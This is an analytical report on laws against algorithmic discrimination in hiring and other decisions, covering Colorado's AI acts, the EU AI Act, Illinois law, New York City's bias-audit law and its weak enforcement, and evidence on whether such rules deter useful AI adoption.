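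That is true, but somebody has to carry the burden of proof, and only the company has the evidence. A rejected applicant can't know how long the recruiter spent on her file. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on hiring, reports that the attorney general kept a presumption when he adopted the final rules on 19 November. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume that the software influenced the decision when it produces a score, rank or recommendation that the employer reviews before or during the decision.

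EPIC complained at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility. Business groups there asked for more time to comply, as Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months after publication. The Department of Law had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

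### Appeal to a human

Once the warehouse company has rejected the woman, she can ask for a person to reconsider. SB 26-189 requires the reviewer to be trained, look at the primary evidence, understand the software's main limitations, have the power to overturn the decision, and not default to the score. The 2024 act required human review without defining it.

The newer act is weaker on when a company has to offer human review, because it requires review only where it is commercially reasonable, rather than wherever it is technically feasible. It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to reread an application. But a company that rejects 10,000 people a year could argue that rereading their applications isn't commercially reasonable, and the attorney general or a court will have to decide how much expense is too much.

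In California, a business must either let people opt out of the automated process beforehand or let them appeal the result to someone who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. The EU also requires safeguards before a decision is made. Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand and override them, and organisations that use these systems must assign someone competent to oversee them.

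Appeals, like explanations, deal with one case at a time, so a reviewer may correct the woman's score and never notice that hundreds of other women scored too low. Appeals also help only the people who make them. Applicants with poor English or two jobs may be less likely to appeal, and they are often the people equity policy is supposed to protect.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment makes an organisation examine the system before anyone complains. Under the 2024 act, the warehouse company, or a contractor, would have had to write down:

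- the software's purpose, use and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about it
- the kinds of data that went in and the results that came out
- how the company measured performance, informed applicants and monitored the system.

An employer would have had to keep its assessment records for three years after it stopped using the software, and the attorney general could have demanded them. The act exempted the assessments from Colorado's open-records law, so the public could not have demanded them. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff would have been exempt from the assessment and record-keeping requirements if they used the software as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any comparable assessment from the developer.

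The act required the company to analyze foreseeable risks and provide "any metrics" it used, but did not specifically require it to compare results between groups. A conscientious company would have compared men's and women's scores anyway, but a careless one might have copied out the developer's assurances. The act also didn't require the company to report how fair its hiring had been before it bought the software, so an assessor could record a racial gap without knowing whether the software had widened or narrowed it.

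The EU's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, is mandatory for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a national regulator.

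This assessment covers more kinds of harm than Colorado's did, since fundamental rights include privacy and free expression, but fewer organisations have to complete it. A public hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients would have to, but the warehouse company, as an ordinary private employer, would not. Kaminski's warning about forms that companies fill in about themselves applies to both assessments, because no outsider has to check the answers.

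### A duty of care

A duty of care requires an organisation to act on what it finds. The 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the warehouse company's assessment had shown that its software marked down applicants with foreign degrees for no good reason, the company could not have filed the assessment and done nothing about the problem.

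The duty was weaker than it sounds, because a court would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it had completed the required paperwork, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. This presumption gave companies some certainty and a reason to do the assessments, but it risked making the paperwork the real standard. The duty was harder to evade because deployers also had to run a risk management programme, which they could base on the NIST framework, and both deployers and developers had to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

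Reporting requirements can also discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test its software won't discover anything to report. The 2024 act partly dealt with this by requiring deployers to check each system for discrimination every year.

The EU's AI Act gives developers many specific duties rather than a general duty of care against discrimination. They must manage risks throughout a system's life, examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system, and keep it accurate and secure. In hiring and most other listed uses, developers certify their own compliance, as in the draft that Kaminski criticised. National regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

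### Liability for discriminatory effects

Under a duty of care, a company that took every reasonable precaution has complied even if its software discriminates. Liability for effects is stricter because a company can be found liable despite those precautions.

Illinois has used this approach in employment since 1 January 2026. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and must tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. The law applies to most employers with at least one employee in the state. It doesn't require an audit or an assessment, so employers must work out for themselves how to avoid liability.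 The state had drafted detailed rules on the notices, but as of June 2026 it had postponed them.

SB 26-189 is less of a retreat on liability than elsewhere. It confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when software influences a decision, and it requires courts to divide liability according to fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the software as intended. The act also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its standard contract to shift all the risk to a small employer. Individuals can't sue under SB 26-189, but they can still sue under the older laws.

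To prove discrimination, the woman with a score of 41 needs figures on how the software treats women in general, and her explanation letter doesn't contain them. She may get them if a court orders the company to hand over its records, but first she has to find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. Cunningham and Witt report that under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. This gives employers an incentive to produce such figures but doesn't require them to.

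### Prohibition

The EU has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data, such as a face scan, to deduce a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. The police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

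Enforcing a ban takes less evidence than enforcing any other instrument. If emotion-recognition software is banned in call centres, a regulator who finds it in one doesn't have to show that it misreads one group more than another. But a ban removes whatever good the technology might have done, and even improved software stays illegal unless the law changes. Bans therefore suit uses that would be objectionable even if the technology worked perfectly.

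### Rules for the US government's own AI

Governments can also regulate themselves without passing a law. In March 2024 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memo M-24-10 to federal agencies. It required extra safeguards for "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, and check whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. If they could not adequately reduce the resulting discrimination, they had to stop using the system. They also had to consult affected communities, tell people about adverse decisions, and let people opt out of AI decisions where feasible.

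In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with memo M-25-21, which keeps much of the structure. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train staff and, where appropriate, offer an appeal to a human. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

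The memo removed the separate instruction to look for disparities between groups and reduce them. The assessment must still consider civil rights, so an agency may choose to compare groups, but it can probably comply without doing so. Colorado made a similar change a year later, keeping individual appeals but dropping the search for discrimination, so both policies lost the part most likely to reveal a pattern.

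### What a law needs in order to work

All of these instruments except an outright ban depend on someone being able to recognise the harm, so the law has to define it. The 2024 Colorado act referred to "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so companies had to work out what existing discrimination law required of their software. It did not specify which of the fairness measures disputed by ProPublica and Northpointe to use. New York City's audit law instead prescribes a calculation, which is easier to check but may measure the wrong thing.

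A tester then needs data on which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose the warehouse company's software passes 300 of 600 white applicants (50%) and 16 of 40 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If one more Black applicant had failed, the ratio would have been 0.75, and if one more had passed, 0.85. A small employer can therefore pass or fail by luck, and one that never asks applicants their race can't calculate the ratio. The EU AI Act helps a little, since it lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. SB 26-189 neither requires companies to collect such data nor provides it.

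Somebody competent also has to run the test and interpret it. The warehouse company probably employs nobody who can tell an unlucky sample from a biased model. The developer has the expertise but also has a product to sell. Regulators can lack expertise too, and Cunningham and Witt note that New York City's agency made little use of the technical help available to it.

Finally, a law needs an enforcer with enough time. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of SB 26-189, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The department can also draw on its existing staff, but it alone can enforce the act's duties, which apply to employers, landlords, lenders and colleges throughout the state. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the department has brought and how many companies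 it has given time to fix a violation.

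## Have mandatory bias audits reduced discrimination?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and nobody knows whether the audits have made hiring fairer. The law lets most employers decide whether it applies to them, and the city has done little to check. But audits have improved products elsewhere, so New York's experience is a better guide to this law than to auditing in general.

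### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection needed two rounds of rule-making before it could start enforcing the law. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), no other jurisdiction in the world had yet made companies audit commercial algorithms for bias.

The law covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

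*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. US regulators generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but this is a rule of thumb that courts don't treat as the legal test.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool advanced 50 men and 5 women would comply by publishing a ratio of 0.1, and could keep using the tool. Rejected women could still use older discrimination laws, but the department that receives complaints about missing audits doesn't enforce those laws.

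Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not show.

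The law relies on publicity to change employers' behaviour. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, which gives employers a reason to buy fairer ones. This is hard for someone who needs a job, because she has to find the audit, understand it and have somewhere else to apply. She can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because she has a disability. She also can't tell whether a human recruiter would treat her better, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their recruiters are.

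### Null compliance

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all. It may use one and believe the law doesn't cover it, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden an unflattering audit, or posted a good one where the students didn't look. It may also have sent its notices to applicants by email, which is legal. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can identify employers that comply but not those that don't.

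Much of the uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two warehouse companies in Brooklyn could therefore buy the same software and face different requirements. If one calls the 50 applicants with the highest scores, it needs an audit, but the other doesn't if it says its recruiters give the score the same weight as the CV. The software might reject the same people at both companies, but an outsider can't check how much weight the second company's recruiters actually give the score. Colorado's final rules would presume that the score influenced the decision in both cases.

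In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, industry lobbying helped shape both this narrow definition and the decision to leave out disability, pregnancy and age.

Employers that know they are covered may still prefer not to publish an audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the person suing. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes an earlier count of 267 employers, says the researchers suspect that company lawyers may consider it safer to break the audit law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some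 employers avoided the problem by giving up the tools.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% were above 0.8. The researchers thought employers were probably publishing favourable results and withholding others, partly because forthcoming work by other researchers suggested that many hiring tools fall below that threshold. This is plausible but unproven, because careful employers may both choose fairer tools and be more likely to obey the law, which would produce the same pattern.

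### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results were lost unless someone had saved a copy. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with some automation.

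In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were favourable, because each audit can contain many ratios. An audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and fourteen combinations, so it can contain more than 20. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will therefore be chance results in small groups.

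However, the low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and not in comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group less than four-fifths as often as a white group. The other 59% showed no clear trend. Chance could explain many individual cases, but an enforcement agency with access to the tools would have good reason to investigate the 41%.

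Missing data makes favorable audit results as uncertain as unfavorable ones. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits those applicants greatly outnumbered the applicants who had. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out, but not to consider how including them might change the result.

To see how much that could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratio for each group. If *s* people in a group advanced out of *a* who applied, and another *x* applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate is between *s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*). In the example where 50 men and 40 women advanced, suppose another 20 applicants never stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall from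 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women who advanced, the rate would be 60 out of 120, the same as the men's.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the applicants who did answer, the share that could be below 0.8 drops to 28%. Even that allows for the unlikely possibility that the tool rejected every missing person in the group. Readers therefore often can't tell from a published ratio whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but the figures don't show that most tools fail it.

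Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone's race or sex by checking how the tool treated the people who didn't answer. If 9 of the 20 unknown applicants advanced, then even if all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 49 out of 120 and their ratio 0.82. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report how the tool treated these applicants.

Another problem is that the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and use "test data" when real data are too scarce. About 75% of the reports used real data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't measure anything about the tool. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

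Pooling is more defensible, because a small employer may not have enough applicants for a meaningful calculation. But it means an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include some identical results. A Pfizer applicant could read the company's audit without learning anything about how Pfizer uses the tool.

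Some companies advertised their audits as proof of fairness despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm gave a "pass" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Such an audit could do harm if it persuades an employer to trust a biased tool.

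### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement relies mostly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that the department would continue to take an "education-first approach".

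The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined two years of this enforcement and in December 2025 judged it ineffective. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, an applicant who receives no notice may not realise that software rejected her.

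The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, because the department took the names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Companies that published nothing might have worse records.

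*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the city's reply. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect strict enforcement. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether companies renew their audits, and ask the city's technology office for help.

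But the department refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because better complaint handling won't help applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempts it.

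A more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over in 2026. In May, Levine told the council that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) describes cases on matters such as delivery workers' pay, hidden fees and unfair work schedules, but none involving a hiring algorithm. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was listing algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advising employers to inventory their hiring tools. That may mean stricter enforcement is coming, but a law firm's warning to its clients is weak evidence of it.

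The New York City Council is still gathering information too, and its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would handle complaints under consumer protection laws, so it might not help job applicants much.

### Has hiring become fairer?

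None of these studies measures discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced it, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Fewer low ratios in published audits wouldn't show that discrimination had fallen, because employers could be withholding their bad audits.

Comparing one year's audits with the next doesn't help much either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Some of the newer reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Few gave a version number or other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better ratio might reflect a fairer tool, a different set of applicants or chance.

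A convincing study would measure hiring itself. Researchers could compare whom employers hired before and after July 2023, in New York and in similar cities without such a law. They could also send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s, and found that applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method measures the combined effect of software and recruiters, and employers can't opt out of it. Using it in New York both before and after the law took effect would have given the city a much better idea of what its audits achieved.

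### Audits that changed products

The best-known evidence in favour of auditing comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested how accurately facial-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified people as male or female in 1,270 photographs of politicians from Africa and Europe. The software's highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

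In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the companies' newer software and added software from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

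All three audited companies had improved a great deal. Their overall error rates had also fallen, so they had narrowed the gap mainly by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women rather than more errors on other groups. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited before, did worse than all three.

The publicity probably had an effect, because the changes were large and fast and occurred in the group the study had highlighted. But the comparison is not conclusive. It covers only five companies, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test, so they may have been improving too. The retest used the same photographs, which may have favored companies that prepared for that test. The results are also from 2018, so they are weak evidence about current software.

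A more recent case combined an audit with legal pressure. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job and housing advertisements on Facebook, aimed them all at the same audience, and recorded who saw them. The people shown advertisements for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those shown advertisements for taxi drivers were 75% Black, because Facebook's software chose viewers by predicting who would be interested. US housing officials had already opened their own case, so what followed can't be credited to the study alone. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements.

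Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the new system with real advertisements in 2025. It reduced the differences in which groups saw an advertisement, but it made each person more expensive to reach, so the same budget bought a smaller audience. They point out that the settlement allows Meta to level down in this way because it measures the gap between groups, not how many people hear about a home. The audit and the lawsuit changed the product, but people looking for housing may be no better off.

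### Which problems can a better law fix?

The auditors in the facial analysis and Facebook studies chose their own targets, designed their own tests and published whatever they found. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor and posts the result. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company, but still depends on its cooperation. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors who said they had great difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the vague rules would let dishonest employers pick flattering numbers.

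Part of the difficulty is that the law regulates employers, while the vendors that build the software hold most of the information about it. The city has limited power over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national legislature could require vendors to open their systems to auditors, much as Colorado's new act requires developers to give their customers some documents.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes that would remove much of the null compliance. Employers would have to file a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator would publish every audit in one place and keep the old ones. Auditors would examine the cut-offs employers actually use and consider more groups, such as disabled and older applicants. Gerchick and colleagues admit that many of these changes would be difficult and that even all of them together would probably not be enough.

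US legislators have so far been more inclined to drop testing than to improve it. Connecticut based its law on New York's, but Cunningham and Witt note that it requires notices instead of bias audits. Colorado abandoned its impact assessments before they began.

Some problems would remain under any audit law. Small employers would have to choose between unreliable ratios from their own data and ratios pooled across employers, which don't describe their hiring. Applicants could decline to state their race. An auditor who examines one tool may also miss discrimination elsewhere, for instance if the software shortlists men and women equally but a manager then interviews only the men.

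An impact ratio also doesn't show why a gap exists or, without a baseline, whether the tool widened it. If a company's recruiters used to advance women at 0.6 times the rate of men and its new software advances them at 0.75 times, the software has narrowed the gap but still falls short of the four-fifths rule. A law could require the company to record its recruiters' ratio before it installs the software, which would cost little if the company already records who applied and who advanced.

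## Does regulating for harm hold back uses that would help?

Audits can only assess tools that exist. Lobel and other critics argue that rules against harm are part of the reason companies have not built some helpful tools. This causal claim needs more evidence than the complaint that policymakers pay too little attention to helpful uses.

### How rules could have this effect

The simplest way regulating for harm can hold back helpful uses is by raising their cost. An audit costs roughly the same however many people use the tool, so requiring one is a much heavier burden on a product for a small group. For example, a $20,000 audit would cost 2 cents per person for a product with a million users and $10 per person for one with 2,000.

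Fear of blame can also hold back helpful uses. A personnel manager who buys a biased tool may have to explain it to a court or a journalist. If she keeps her biased recruiters, she is breaking the same discrimination laws, but outsiders are less likely to find out. Her safest choice may be to change nothing, and a hospital that never commissions a chatbot runs even less risk of blame.

Limits on collecting data about race or sex could also hold back useful tools, since a developer who doesn't know which applicants are Black can't show that its software helps them. But these limits come mostly from privacy law. Audit laws tend to encourage collecting such data, because impact ratios require it. The EU AI Act also allows sensitive data to be used against bias, but not to find out which groups have no system at all.

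Finally, researchers may study whatever regulators ask about. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents a free audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, offers a small example. It illustrates its fairness threshold with the four-fifths rule, which US regulators devised for hiring, and then applies the toolkit to health care and policing. But *Using large language models to promote health equity* (Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024), a revision of their 2023 paper, suggests that policy mainly followed research. Its sample of papers ends in October 2023, three months after New York began enforcing its audit law and before the EU adopted the AI Act, so neither law can explain much of the research on harm.

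### How an audit can make hiring less fair

A bank has 60 places on a training scheme, and 100 men and 100 women apply. The bank's recruiters pick 40 men and 20 women, an impact ratio of 0.50. The bank then tries a tool that picks 34 men and 26 women, a ratio of 0.76. Six more women get places, but the ratio is still below the 0.80 required by the four-fifths rule. The bank's lawyers don't want to publish the tool's ratio, so the bank drops the tool, and the recruiters go back to picking 40 men and 20 women.

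An insurer has the same number of places and applicants. Its recruiters pick 31 men and 29 women, a ratio of 0.94. Its new tool picks 33 men and 27 women, a ratio of 0.82, which passes the audit. The insurer keeps the tool and advertises the audit, although the tool picks two fewer women than the recruiters did.

The four-fifths rule gives the wrong answer in both cases because it compares the tool with a fixed threshold, whereas each company is choosing between the tool and its recruiters. New York's law would let the bank keep its tool, but the bank would have to publish the tool's impact ratio of 0.76 and would not have to publish the recruiters' ratio of 0.50.

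Comparing a tool only with the baseline would cause a different problem. A tool that picked 39 men and 21 women would do slightly better than the bank's recruiters, so a law that required only improvement would allow it.

### Why the baseline is hard to measure

To make the comparison, the bank must know how many men and women its recruiters rejected before it bought the tool. It may not have kept those records, and it has a reason not to start keeping them, because a ratio of 0.50 in its own files would help any woman who sued.

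Small numbers also make the comparison unreliable. Even if the recruiters and the tool were equally biased, chance alone would make two rounds of hiring on this scale differ by six women or more about one time in five. The insurer's difference of two women is therefore almost no evidence of a difference in bias. Larger employers can get more reliable figures by combining several years, but the jobs, the applicants and the recruiters may all change in that time. Recruiters may also show less bias while they know someone is counting.

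The bank could avoid some of this by having the tool score applicants in the background while its recruiters decide as usual. It could then compare the tool's choices with the recruiters'. It still wouldn't learn whether the tool's choices were better, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. Recruiters who see the scores may also follow them for some applicants and ignore them for others, so the bank needs to compare recruiters who use the tool with recruiters who don't.

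Where a product is missing, people usually have no service at all, which leaves even fewer records. A hospital can count its chatbot's wrong answers more easily than the questions patients never managed to ask.

### Were the older methods worse?

In 2018, Saleiro and colleagues compared models with the baseline on projects their university had done with public agencies. In one project, a large US city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months. On past data, 73% of the people the model picked reoffended, compared with 43% of those picked by the city's existing rule, which ranked people by how often they had been in contact with the justice system.

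The model was biased. Among the people it passed over, 5.6% of Black people and 3.5% of white people went on to reoffend, so a Black person it passed over was 1.6 times as likely as a white person to have been passed over wrongly. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule to these rates would have objected. But Saleiro and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the city's own rule was more biased. If so, rejecting the model would have made things worse.

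They do give figures for an HIV clinic that could offer extra support to about a tenth of its patients and wanted to choose those most likely to drop out of care. The team compared its model with rules that clinicians had written. The table shows, for each method, how many of the patients it did not select later dropped out.

| Patients | Clinicians' rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
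| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| Black patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model did better for all four groups and more than halved the racial gap, in which white patients were worse served. It did less to reduce the gap between the sexes. Men's rate was 1.56 times women's under both methods, so an auditor comparing only ratios would have seen no change.

Saleiro and colleagues conclude that in most of their cases the existing methods were much more biased than the models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three projects, especially since the team had built the models. The existing methods for choosing people in the city and the clinic were also written rules, which may be more or less biased than a recruiter's judgment. Their work shows that a biased tool can improve on what it replaces, but it is too old and too small to show how often that happens.

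### Do rules reduce the use of AI?

Some real employers resemble the bank in the example. In 2024, a year after New York's audit law took effect, Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that he had heard from employers that were giving up AI tools they already used. Some of his clients feared that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without the tools, because private equity firms and investment banks have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth.

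This is one lawyer's account of what employers told him, and nobody had measured whether their applicants became less diverse. At the time, the city had not taken action against any employer, so these companies were probably more worried about publicity and lawsuits than about the city's fines. Null compliance also makes it impossible to tell how many such employers there were.

An experiment on more than a thousand US managers gives better evidence. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, randomly assigned some managers to read about regulation before answering questions about their plans. Some read about a proposed law that would require companies to assess their own algorithms. Others read about their industry's regulator, California's privacy law, or how existing negligence, labour and civil rights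 laws already apply to AI. The managers then said how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was about 3.4.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the team's own summary, reports that all four kinds of information lowered that number. The trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms, as the argument about compliance costs would predict. It appeared in health care and retail but not in the car and transport industries. Managers also moved part of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, mainly from staff training and products bought from outside vendors. If managers really behaved this way, a small company selling a specialised tool would lose customers.

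The effect of reading about existing law suggests that managers could remain nervous even if a legislature repealed every AI act. One benefit was that every kind of information made managers attach more importance to safety, although they responded less to concerns about bias.

The experiment measured managers' intentions minutes after they had read a reminder of legal risk. It didn't measure whether the AI they gave up would have helped or harmed anyone. It may also be out of date, because Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) had already described it in a draft, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, three years before ChatGPT appeared, when fewer managers had used AI themselves.

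The best recent figures on actual AI use come from Europe. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a large official survey of companies with at least ten employees to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They looked at how many companies used three or more kinds of AI, and at what companies said was stopping them.

On average between 2021 and 2024, companies used less AI in industries where more of them worried about legal uncertainty, ethics or privacy. The relationship was modest, with extensive use 0.16 standard deviations lower where these worries were one standard deviation more common, after allowing for differences in skills, costs and other factors. By 2025 the relationship had disappeared, and lower use was instead associated with lack of expertise, poor data and incompatible systems.

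If the AI Act were the main obstacle, one might expect legal worries to have mattered more in 2025, a year after the EU adopted it. But its duties for high-risk systems had not begun, so the figures can't show what those duties will do. The survey also doesn't separate worries about bias rules from other legal worries. Cette and colleagues link strict "digital market regulation" with lower use, but their measure concerns competition policy rather than AI law.

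Regulation can look like a large or a small obstacle depending on which companies in the same survey are counted. Among EU companies that had considered AI but didn't use it, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences and 70.31% cited missing expertise, the Bulgarian business association BCCI reports in *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Among all European businesses, unclear legal consequences deterred 7.51% (Euronews, 2026). The 53.61% figure is more relevant to whether law changes decisions, because most companies have never seriously considered AI. But a company that lacks both expertise and legal certainty may still not adopt AI if a government addresses only one of these problems.

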